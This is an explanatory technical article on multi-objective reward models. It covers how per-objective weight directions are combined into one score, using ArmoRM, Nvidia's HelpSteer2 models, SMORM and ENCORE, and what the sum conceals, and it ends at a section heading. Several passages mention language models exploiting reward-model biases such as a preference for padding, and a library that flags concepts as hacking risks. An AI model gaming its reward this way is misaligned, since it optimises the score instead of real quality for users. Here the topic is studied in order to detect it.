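# Combining the objectives of a reward model into one direction, and what the combination hides

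## What is a reward direction, and why does a reward model have several?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most reward models return one score, but some return several, for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and then combine them into one. Each score is computed with its own list of weights, and those weights define a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. Combining the scores therefore usually means combining their directions into one.

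Training doesn't need a learned reward model when a program can check the answer, as it can for a sum or for code that has to pass tests, because the result of the check can serve as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning for language models, advises making the task checkable wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't. For such tasks, developers use a learned reward model or a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria that another language model assesses one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubric scores also end up in a single reward. Rubrics therefore raise a similar question about what a combined score hides, even though they involve no weight vectors.

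### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected, but doesn't score either one. Training has to find scores that would account for many such choices.

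The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response to

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, which is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. If both responses get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss changes fastest with the score gap when the model has the order wrong. At a gap of −2, increasing the gap lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.88 per point, compared with 0.12 at a gap of +2.

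The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement. The scale can look arbitrary in practice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a strong Bradley-Terry model whose scores on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs for reward models, ran from −33.50 to about 2.65. A score of −5 from such a model means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

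### The linear head and its direction

Developers normally build a reward model out of an existing language model. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of activations for every token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that vector has 4,096 coordinates. The reward model takes the final layer's vector at the last token, which can carry information from the whole prompt and response because the network processes text from left to right. This vector is the hidden state, h. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard design, a small linear layer, the head, then turns the hidden state into a score:

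r = w·h + b.

Here w is a weight vector with as many coordinates as h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. For example, if w = (2, 1), h = (3, 1) and b = 0, the score is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7.

How much the score changes depends on the direction in which the hidden state moves. A step of (2, 1), which points along w, adds 2×2 + 1×1 = 5. A step of (1, −2), which has the same length, adds 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. The reverse of the first step, (−2, −1), subtracts 5. Among all steps of a given length, the step along w raises the score most, and any step that raises the score must have a positive component along w. In this sense, w is a reward direction. The constant b cancels when two responses are compared, since r_chosen − r_rejected = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected). A Bradley-Terry model with a linear head therefore ranks two responses by how far the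 difference between their hidden states points along w.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, uses this vector as the axis of every analysis. Nadaf cautions that only the last step is linear. The layers that turn a text into h are nonlinear, so w describes how the head converts a hidden state into a score, but not which change to the wording would move the hidden state in that direction.

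### Several ratings, several directions

Some datasets hold more than a choice between two responses. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A head for such data needs five outputs. It replaces the single vector w with a matrix W of k rows and d columns, where k is the number of objectives (the qualities that the model scores) and d is the length of the hidden state. Each row is the weight vector for one objective, or its per-objective direction, and the i-th score is

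r_i = w_i·h + b_i.

Fitting these rows to the ratings is called multi-objective regression. The loss is the squared error, summed over the objectives. If a response is rated 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3.2 and 1.5, the loss on that response is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. The loss compares each response with its own ratings, not with another response, so the scores have a fixed meaning on the rating scale. For helpfulness, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful.

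The running example from here on is ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It has 19 objectives, drawn from eight datasets, so its W has 19 rows of 4,096 numbers. They started from a trained Bradley-Terry reward model, froze everything below its head, and fitted only a new linear layer. All 19 rows are applied to the same hidden state, so the angles between them are meaningful.

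The two kinds of head can also share one network. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a single Bradley-Terry vector and a set of regression vectors to the same hidden state and trains everything together. The vectors are the same kind of geometric object, but they are trained on different labels.

### What the separate scores are for

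One reason to keep ratings separate is that a binary choice discards information. The ArmoRM paper points out that, after conversion to chosen and rejected, a pair with ratings of 1 and 5 looks exactly like a pair with ratings of 2 and 3. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the label also omits which quality decided the choice and how much each one mattered. A Bradley-Terry model can only infer this from patterns across many pairs.

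Ratings also lose information, because a five-step scale is too coarse to record small differences between responses. The Nvidia team collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses. In 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them.

Another reason to have several reward directions is that they make the reward model easier to inspect. The ArmoRM paper gives the example of a response whose score comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who saw only the total would miss this, but separate scores would let them catch the reward model's preference for padding before a language model learns to exploit it.

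Separate scores also let people adjust the trade-off. Users disagree about length, and a model that serves the average user will serve some of them badly. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) let a user state a preference as a pair of numbers such as (0.8, −0.6), meaning 0.8 times the helpfulness score minus 0.6 times the verbosity score. With made-up scores, a response with 3 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity gets 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and a shorter one with 2.5 and 1 gets 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. Wang, Lin and colleagues also call (0.8, −0.6) a direction, but it is in the two-dimensional space of scores, while the per-objective directions in W are in the much larger space of hidden states.

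It is less clear whether several objectives make a reward model more accurate. Ratings on many qualities are harder to collect than simple choices, so there are fewer of them. In the Nvidia comparison, a regression head for helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and a head for all five qualities scored 92.4. The difference is small, but it is not evidence that extra objectives improve the ranking by themselves. But Zhang and colleagues found that training the regression vectors alongside the Bradley-Terry vector made even the Bradley-Terry score harder to exploit on prompts unlike those in the training data.

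### Why one number is still needed

One response might score 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while another scores 2 for both. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so ranking them requires deciding, explicitly or implicitly, how many points of safety a point of helpfulness is worth.

The common uses of a reward model all require a single score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so the responses must be ranked on one scale. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) increases the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so the reward must be a single number. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most work on training language models for several objectives reduces the rewards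 to a scalar. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), a design with five scores, averages them, so each has a weight of one fifth. ArmoRM instead sets the coefficients, the weights in the sum, separately for each prompt.

### Angles between vectors, correlations between scores

Two numbers describe how a pair of objectives relate, and people often confuse them. The first is the cosine of the angle between the objectives' weight vectors, which depends only on those vectors. In the earlier example of a hidden state with two coordinates, suppose the helpfulness vector is (2, 1) and the verbosity vector is (1, 2). Their dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and each vector has length √5. The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths, 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

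A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. A cosine of 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles), like (2, 1) and (−1, 2). A cosine of −1 means they point in opposite directions, like (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The cosine between two rows of W is called the weight cosine, and computing it requires no responses.

Correlation does take responses. Here are four invented ones, scored with the same two vectors and b = 0:

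| Response | Hidden state | Helpfulness score | Verbosity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | 3 | −3 |
| B | (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 |
| C | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| D | (−2, −2) | −6 | −6 |

Both columns of scores average zero. The variance of a score is its average squared difference from its mean, which for helpfulness is (9 + 9 + 36 + 36) / 4 = 22.5. Verbosity has the same variance. The covariance is the average product of the two scores' differences from their means, which is (−9 − 9 + 36 + 36) / 4 = 13.5. It is positive when the two scores tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of each variance, and it always lies between −1 and 1. The score correlation of the two objectives over these four responses is 13.5 / 22.5 = 0.6.

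The weight cosine was 0.8, so the two measures already differ. If A moves to (6, −6) and B to (−6, 6), twice as far out, while C and D stay where they are, the covariance becomes (−36 − 36 + 36 + 36) / 4 = 0, so the correlation is also 0. The cosine is still 0.8 because the weight vectors have not changed.

The literature uses both measures, sometimes in very similar language. The ArmoRM paper reports that most of its objectives are "highly correlated with verbosity", which is a claim about scores, and its correction uses responses from one dataset, UltraFeedback. Nadaf's library instead sorts pairs of objectives by cosine, labeling them "aligned" above 0.5, "orthogonal" between −0.2 and 0.2, and "in-conflict" below −0.3. The scores of an "orthogonal" pair can still rise together on real text.

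## How are the separate scores combined, and is the result one direction?

The simplest way to combine several scores is to multiply each one by a fixed coefficient and add up the results:

R = c_1 r_1 + c_2 r_2 + … + c_k r_k.

Each score r_i is a linear function of the hidden state, w_i·h + b_i, so the sum is linear too. Collecting the terms gives

R = (c_1 w_1 + … + c_k w_k)·h + (c_1 b_1 + … + c_k b_k).

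The vector in the first bracket is the aggregate direction, or Wᵀc in matrix notation. The second bracket is a constant that is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect rankings. Because the identity is exact, a developer could replace all k heads with the aggregate direction and the constant and get the same combined score for every text.

With coefficients of 0.8 and −0.6, the earlier helpfulness vector (2, 1) and verbosity vector (1, 2) combine into the aggregate direction (1.6 − 0.6, 0.8 − 1.2) = (1, −0.4). A hidden state of (3, 1) scores 7 for helpfulness and 5 for verbosity, which combine to 5.6 − 3 = 2.6. Applying the aggregate direction to that hidden state gives the same score, 3 − 0.4 = 2.6.

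### Fixed coefficients in Nvidia's reward models

Nvidia has published the coefficients for two of its reward models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3 and a 340-billion-parameter model built on Nvidia's Nemotron-4. Each has five heads, one for each HelpSteer2 rating.

| Objective | 340B model | 70B model, on RewardBench | 70B model, for training |
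|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0 |

The paper misprints the 0.3 as "0, 3", but the model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, lists the weights correctly and recommends them to anyone who wants a single score. (Nvidia marks the hosted version, NVIDIA's *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, as deprecated.) Suppose a response scores 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. The 340B model's combined score is 0.90 + 2.22 + 1.84 + 0.94 − 0.66 = 5.24. One more point of verbosity would lower it to 4.91.

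A negative coefficient on verbosity doesn't guarantee that the aggregate direction penalizes longer text, because the other scores may change too. If a response is one point more verbose and one point more complex, the combined score rises by 0.47 − 0.33 = 0.14. In the two-coordinate example, a step along the verbosity vector (1, 2) raises the verbosity score by 5 and the helpfulness score by 4, so the combined score rises by 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, even though the verbosity coefficient is −0.6.

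The coefficients are also a poor guide to how much Nvidia values each quality. In the 340B model, correctness has more than twice the coefficient of helpfulness, but annotators' ratings of the two have a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other would probably change few rankings. Nvidia searched for the coefficients that worked best on RewardBench, then reported the models' accuracy on that benchmark. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that this kind of search risks data leakage, meaning that the coefficients may fit the test itself.

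One reward model can have more than one aggregate direction, as the last two columns of the table show. Nvidia's Wang and colleagues used all five scores when they measured the 70B model's accuracy on RewardBench (88.8%), but dropped complexity and verbosity from the sum when they used the same model to train language models. The benchmark result is therefore for a different direction from the one used as the training reward.

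### ArmoRM's heads and its verbosity correction

ArmoRM starts with a linear layer of the same kind, but adds a correction and a gating network. Wang and colleagues fitted its 19 heads by ordinary linear regression on saved hidden states, which needed only a CPU. They first rescaled the ratings from every dataset to between 0 and 1. No response had all 19 ratings. For example, a response from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, had five, so it contributed only to the loss for those five heads.

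Five of the 19 objectives come from HelpSteer, five from the general dataset UltraFeedback, and five from CodeUltraFeedback, a programming dataset. One is safety, and the other three are overall quality ratings from other datasets. Some objectives are nearly duplicates, since HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include helpfulness, and HelpSteer's correctness closely resembles UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the judges and rubrics differed. About 200 people rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback.

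Most of the 19 scores tend to rise with verbosity. The gating network can't compensate for this, because it produces only non-negative coefficients, and a non-negative mix of scores that favor length will usually favor length too. ArmoRM therefore subtracts some of the verbosity score from each objective before combining them:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbose.

The paper chooses each λ_i so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity over the responses in UltraFeedback. It uses Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of two sets of scores instead of their values. With the ordinary correlation from the previous section, λ_i would be the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of verbosity. For responses A to D in the earlier table, that is 13.5 / 22.5 = 0.6. The corrected helpfulness scores are then 4.8, −4.8, 2.4 and −2.4, and their covariance with verbosity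 is (−14.4 − 14.4 + 14.4 + 14.4) / 4 = 0.

This correction is linear, so it changes each objective's direction from w_i to w_i − λ_i w_verbose. In the example, helpfulness moves from (2, 1) to (2, 1) − 0.6 × (1, 2) = (1.4, −0.2). The cosine between the new vector and the verbosity vector is 0.32, so the two directions still aren't orthogonal. The correction removes a correlation between scores on a particular set of responses, and the correlation can return on other responses.

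### How the gating network chooses coefficients

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed coefficients are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, but little when a student asks for help with algebra. The gating network therefore sets the coefficients for each prompt, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt as its input. The model already computes this vector when it scores a response, and the response can't influence the vector because it comes later.

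The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. It ends in a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The result is a list of 19 coefficients, g(x), where x is the prompt.

Wang and colleagues trained the gating network by freezing everything else and applying the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs from ten preference datasets. The heads were fitted to ratings between 0 and 1, so the combined scores of two responses differ by very little. The loss therefore multiplies the difference by a trainable factor that starts at 100. At that starting value, a difference of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The training data don't label which objectives suit which prompts, so the network has to find coefficients that reproduce the choices in the pairs.

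### One direction per prompt

All of these steps fit into one formula. ArmoRM's heads have no constants, so the 19 raw scores are r = Wh. Let T be the 19-by-19 correction matrix, which is the identity matrix with λ_i subtracted from the i-th entry of the verbosity row. The corrected scores are then r′ = Tᵀr, and the combined score is

R = g(x)·r′ = g(x)ᵀ Tᵀ W h = (Wᵀ T g(x))·h.

The effective direction for prompt x is therefore

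w(x) = Wᵀ T g(x).

The product T g(x) contains the coefficients on the raw scores, so w(x) has the same form as Wᵀc in Nvidia's models, except that c now depends on the prompt. Two responses A and B to the same prompt have the same g(x), so R_A − R_B = w(x)·(h_A − h_B) exactly. In a longer conversation, the prompt is everything before the final response, so both responses must follow the same earlier messages.

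The direction usually changes with the prompt. Ignoring the correction, suppose the helpfulness vector is (2, 1) and the safety vector is (−1, 2). On an algebra question, the gating network might assign weights of 0.9 to helpfulness and 0.1 to safety, which gives a direction of (1.7, 1.1). On a question about poisons, it might assign 0.2 and 0.8, which gives (−0.4, 1.8). These directions are about 70 degrees apart. If response A's hidden state minus response B's is (1, −1), A scores 0.6 higher than B on the algebra question and 2.2 lower on the question about poisons. A single direction would have to rank A and B the same way on both prompts, so it could not match both results. A model with a gating network therefore generally has no global direction.

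ArmoRM's directions are all weighted averages of the same 19 corrected vectors, so they lie in a subspace of at most 19 dimensions out of 4,096. A single vector might still rank most pairs correctly if w(x) turned only a little between prompts, or turned toward directions in which two responses rarely differ.

In the conference version of the ArmoRM paper, Wang and colleagues tested replacing the gating network with 19 fixed coefficients, learned in the same setup and with the verbosity correction in place. The overall RewardBench score fell from 89.0 to 84.9. Most of the loss came from Chat Hard, which tests choices between two good answers, where accuracy fell from 76.8% to 62.3%. Reasoning fell from 97.3% to 92.5%, and safety fell by only 2 points. On ordinary chat, accuracy rose from 96.9% to 99.4%.

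The original Bradley-Terry model, whose frozen network ArmoRM uses, scored 83.6 overall with a single direction. Learning fixed coefficients for 19 objectives added 1.3 points, and letting the coefficients vary by prompt added another 4.1. So most of ArmoRM's advantage over the original model on this benchmark depended on using different directions for different prompts.

Scores from Bradley-Terry training may not be comparable between prompts. The training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so, as Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out, a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 2 on another. ArmoRM's regression heads don't have this problem, but its gating network was trained only on comparisons within a prompt, so its combined scores don't necessarily keep the fixed meaning of the 19 ratings that go into them.

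### The model card's example and the plain mean

RLHFlow, the project that released ArmoRM, includes a worked example in the model card. The user asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a list of nine words. The code computes the coefficients T g(x), multiplies them by the raw scores, and confirms that the sum matches the model's score to within a small tolerance. It then prints the three largest coefficients by absolute value, which are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for HelpSteer verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback instruction-following.

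The negative coefficient must come from the correction, since the gating network can't produce one. Writing out the verbosity row of T g(x) gives

c_verbose(x) = g_verbose(x) − Σ λ_i g_i(x).

The coefficient is negative whenever the penalties collected from all the objectives exceed the weight that the gating network gives to verbosity itself.

The largest coefficient is stranger because it is for code complexity, and a request for synonyms has nothing to do with code. The code-complexity head probably also responds to something useful in ordinary text, which the gating network could use because it was trained only to predict choices. Whatever the reason, an objective's name is an unreliable guide to what its score contributes on a given prompt, which weakens the case for reading ArmoRM's coefficients as an explanation of its judgments.

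The reward-lens library uses a different direction for ArmoRM. Its analyses need one vector, and by default Nadaf supplies the plain mean of the 19 rows of W:

w̄ = (w_1 + … + w_19) / 19.

This gives every raw score a coefficient of 1/19, or about 0.053, on every prompt. It leaves out the gating network and the verbosity correction.

| Objective | Coefficient in the model card's example | Coefficient in the plain mean |
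|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 | 0.053 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.109 | 0.053 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 | 0.053 |

Verbosity has opposite signs in the two directions. With the other scores held constant, a more verbose answer to the synonym question lowers ArmoRM's own score but raises the score along the mean. The mean also depends on which datasets were available. The five programming objectives make up 26% of it and safety makes up 5%, even when the user asks how to hurt someone. The mean counts a quality twice if it appears under two different names.

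Nadaf defends the mean as "the right approximation for aggregate analyses", which aim to show an average reward direction. The library also returns the full matrix for work on individual objectives. But Nadaf warns in the technical appendix that the effective direction changes with the prompt, and that any single direction "that pretends otherwise would be misleading". The two statements are compatible if the mean is only a rough summary of the heads, but they conflict when someone uses the mean to explain why ArmoRM preferred one response to another, because that preference came from w(x).

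For models with a single head, the library splits the reward into contributions from each layer and checks that they add up to the model's score. Along ArmoRM's mean direction, the contributions add up to the average of the 19 raw scores, which generally differs from the score the model returns.

### Checking whether the mean is good enough

The mean could still rank responses well. If most of the 19 scores rise and fall together, many sets of coefficients will produce similar rankings. A user can test this on prompts that each have two responses by counting how often w̄·(h_A − h_B) has the same sign as the difference between ArmoRM's own scores, R_A − R_B. An unrelated direction would match the sign on about half the pairs. The hidden states must be taken after the network's final normalization step, since that is what the heads receive.

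Accuracy on human preferences can't replace this test, because the mean and the model's own score could each pick the preferred response 90% of the time and still disagree on up to 20% of pairs. The cosine between w̄ and w(x) isn't enough either, because the ranking also depends on how hidden states differ between real responses. Pairs that differ mostly in length should be counted separately, since one direction can reward verbosity while the other penalizes it.

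If agreement is poor, the user can switch to w(x), which takes little extra work because the released model provides both g(x) and T. For an analysis that needs one vector for a whole dataset, Wᵀ T ḡ is a closer approximation than the plain mean, where ḡ is the average of g(x) over the dataset's prompts. It keeps the verbosity correction and reflects the coefficients the model typically uses, but because it is an average, it can be wrong about individual prompts. The choice of direction also affects how to interpret Nadaf's results with the library, which a later section discusses.

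### Learning an overall direction alongside the objectives

Another option is to learn the overall direction from preference labels. Zhang and colleagues do this in SMORM, which trains a Bradley-Terry vector w_S and a set of regression vectors on one hidden state. They consider three final scores, which are the preference head alone, the mean of the objective heads, and the average of the two. All three use fixed coefficients, so each gives the same direction for every prompt. In the second version, the mean direction gives the model's actual score by design, which isn't true of ArmoRM.

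Since SMORM learns w_S separately, it isn't obvious that a response with a high preference score also does well on the objectives. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that links the two. Let r_s be the preference score and r_m the mean of the objective scores. Under their assumptions, there are constants c and ε, neither of them negative, such that every response satisfies

r_m ≥ c r_s − ε.

The main assumption is positive correlation, meaning that the changes in the objectives' scores don't add up to a negative number when measured along the average difference in hidden state from rejected to chosen responses. For example, going from rejected to chosen responses might raise helpfulness by 0.5 and correctness by 0.4 while lowering verbosity by 0.2. The total is 0.7, so the assumption holds. Individual objectives can therefore move against the preference labels, as long as the others make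 up for it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because annotators generally choose responses with better ratings overall. That seems fair for qualities like helpfulness and correctness. The argument is weaker when the list includes many qualities that people don't want more of, or when the preference data and the ratings come from very different kinds of prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also infer, correctly, that a higher preference score guarantees a higher lower bound on the objective mean, but the mean itself can still be lower. If c = 0.5 and ε = 1, a response with a preference score of 4 must have an objective mean of at least 1, and one with a preference score of 2 must have a mean of at least 0. The first could have a mean of 1.2 and the second a mean of 3. Moreover, the theorem assumes that hidden states are bounded in length, and under that assumption an inequality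 of this form holds between any two linear scores if ε is large enough. The result is therefore informative only if ε is small, and the theorem doesn't give a numerical value for ε.

The experiments are better evidence that the two kinds of head help each other. Zhang and colleagues first trained only the objective heads, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and ratings from HelpSteer2, and the mean of those heads scored 66.0 on RewardBench. When they also trained the preference head, on 40,000 preference pairs, the mean of the objective heads scored 79.9. To compare their method with larger systems, they added a gating network like ArmoRM's. Their 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on the four main categories of RewardBench, using about 20,000 rated examples compared with ArmoRM's 585,400. However, the gating network makes the direction depend on the prompt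 again.

### Setting coefficients by entropy

ENCORE keeps fixed coefficients but avoids both a search on the benchmark and a gating network. Li and colleagues designed it for safety, where each objective is a rule such as avoiding discrimination or protecting privacy. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on ten rules. For each rule, they computed the entropy of the ratings and how often the ratings favored the response people chose. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

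Rules with higher entropy turned out to be less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one of the two source datasets, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together. Li and colleagues suggest that a rule with evenly spread ratings behaves like random guessing. They therefore give the k-th rule, with entropy H_k, a coefficient of

c_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / τ),

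where τ controls how strongly the formula penalizes entropy and is 2 by default. Suppose one rule spreads its ratings evenly over five values, for an entropy of 1.61, and another gives 90% of responses one rating and 10% another, for an entropy of 0.33. With only these two rules, the coefficients are 0.34 and 0.66. A very large τ makes all coefficients equal, and a τ near zero puts almost all the weight on the rule with the lowest entropy. The coefficients don't change with the prompt, so linear heads again give one aggregate direction.

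On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE outperformed equal coefficients, random coefficients and a Bradley-Terry model. Li and colleagues also justify the method theoretically. If a rule rates correct responses no higher than incorrect ones, it contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, so its coefficient will stay near zero if it starts there.

But the theorem is about uninformative rules, and a rule with high entropy can still be informative. ENCORE would penalize a rule that used all five ratings equally often, even if it ranked every pair correctly. It would give the largest coefficient to a rule that gave every response the same rating, although that rule couldn't distinguish any two responses. The method therefore relies on the observed link between entropy and accuracy, and each reported correlation is based on only ten rules, all about safety. The formula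 also can't produce a negative coefficient. That suits rules that describe only desirable behavior, but a model with a verbosity head, such as ArmoRM, would need a separate correction.

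## What does a sum of reward directions lose?

Adding several per-objective directions together replaces them with a single vector. Its similarity to each original direction depends on the coefficients, the lengths of the original vectors and the angles between them. The Gram matrix, G, records these lengths and angles. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product w_i·w_j, where w_i is the direction for objective i, so the diagonal holds the squared lengths.

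Let a be the aggregate direction, c_1 w_1 + … + c_k w_k. Then

a·w_j = (Gc)_j,

‖a‖² = cᵀGc,

cos(a, w_j) = (Gc)_j / (‖w_j‖ √(cᵀGc)).

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, and (Gc)_j is the sum of the entries in row j of G, each multiplied by its coefficient. Adding w_j to the hidden state changes the combined score by (Gc)_j.

For the earlier helpfulness vector (2, 1) and verbosity vector (1, 2), the rows of G are (5, 4) and (4, 5). With coefficients of 0.8 and −0.6, Gc is (1.6, 0.2) and cᵀGc is 1.16. The aggregate direction has a cosine of 0.66 with helpfulness and 0.08 with verbosity. Because its cosine with verbosity is positive, a step along the verbosity vector raised the combined score in the earlier example, despite verbosity's negative coefficient.

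### The average of orthogonal objectives

Suppose k objectives have orthogonal weight vectors of length 1, and a developer takes their plain mean. G then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every coefficient is 1/k. Each entry of Gc is 1/k, and cᵀGc is also 1/k, so the cosine between the mean and every objective is

(1/k) / √(1/k) = 1/√k.

| Number of objectives | Cosine with each one | Angle |
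|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 5 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 19 | 0.23 | 77° |

With 19 objectives, the angle between the mean and each objective is closer to 90° than to 0°. No other direction would be close to all of them either, because the squared cosines between a vector and a set of orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1. A direction that is closer than the mean to one objective must be further from another.

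A cosine of 0.23 is still far from chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. But someone who expects a cosine near 1 when a reward model rewards a quality could easily dismiss 0.23 as weak.

This affects one check in Nadaf's library, which measures the cosine between a concept direction and the reward direction. The concept direction is the average difference in hidden state between texts that show a quality and texts that don't. The library flags a concept as a hacking risk if it is well aligned with the reward and known to be exploitable. For ArmoRM, the default reward direction is the mean of 19 heads. If those heads were orthogonal and equally long, a concept direction identical to one of them would have a cosine of only 0.23 with the mean. A low cosine therefore doesn't rule out that one of the heads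 rewards exactly that concept.

### Opposed objectives cancel

Suppose helpfulness and safety have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.8, and coherence is orthogonal to both. For example, the vectors could be (1, 0, 0), (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With equal coefficients, their sum is (0.2, 0.6, 1), which has a cosine of 0.85 with coherence but only 0.17 with helpfulness and with safety.

All three objectives have the same coefficient, but an auditor who saw only the sum would probably conclude that this model mainly rewards coherence and gives a little weight to helpfulness and safety. The auditor would also miss the conflict between helpfulness and safety, because the sum has a small positive cosine with each. A step along the helpfulness vector raises the helpfulness score by 1 and lowers the safety score by 0.8, so the total rises by 0.2. Raising coherence alone by 0.2 would increase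 the total by the same amount. If the cosine between helpfulness and safety were −1, the two vectors would cancel, and the sum would be the coherence vector.

The conflict appears in the Gram matrix, where the entry for helpfulness and safety is −0.8. Nadaf's conflict analysis can run on the separate rows of W and would label this pair "in-conflict". But a negative cosine doesn't guarantee that the two scores move in opposite directions on real text.

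### Near-copies outvote other objectives

Counting a quality more than once can change which response wins. Suppose three objectives have the same unit vector, and a fourth, safety, has a unit vector orthogonal to it. If all four coefficients are 1, the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the three copies and 0.32 with safety. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B on each copy and 2 points lower on safety, A wins by 3 − 2 = 1. If the developer had included only one of the copies, B would have won by 1.

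The copies can be approximate. If the three vectors have cosines of 0.9 with one another, the sum has a cosine of 0.91 with each of them and 0.33 with safety.

Some of ArmoRM's scores overlap this much in practice. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) used it to score 400 responses from a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The score for HelpSteer helpfulness had a correlation of 0.98 with correctness, 0.91 with coherence, 0.10 with complexity and −0.16 with verbosity. Correlated scores don't establish that the weight vectors are close. The human ratings overlap too. When neither rating was tied, helpfulness and correctness favored different responses in 2.7% of HelpSteer pairs, compared with 20.2% for helpfulness and complexity.

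If a developer rescaled the five HelpSteer scores to a variance of 1 and added them, these correlations would give helpfulness a covariance with the total of 1 + 0.98 + 0.91 + 0.10 − 0.16, or about 2.8. If the five scores were uncorrelated, it would be 1. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general result that positively correlated rewards raise each other's covariance with the total, which changes their effective weights in training.

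Heads that measure the same quality but were fitted to different datasets make different mistakes, so their average can be more reliable than any one of them. A developer can get this benefit by averaging the heads first and giving the average a single coefficient.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which describes a training method for medical language models, automatically reduces the weight of overlapping rewards. It multiplies each reward's weight by 1 / (1 + s), where s is the sum of the absolute values of that reward's correlations with all the others. Three copies of the same reward would each get a factor of 1/3, and an uncorrelated fourth reward would get 1, so the copies would together count as much as the fourth. But because the formula uses absolute values, it also reduces the weight of rewards that conflict. Two rewards with a correlation of −0.8 would each get a factor of 0.56,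 so a safety reward could lose weight because it often conflicted with a helpfulness reward.

### Long vectors dominate a plain mean

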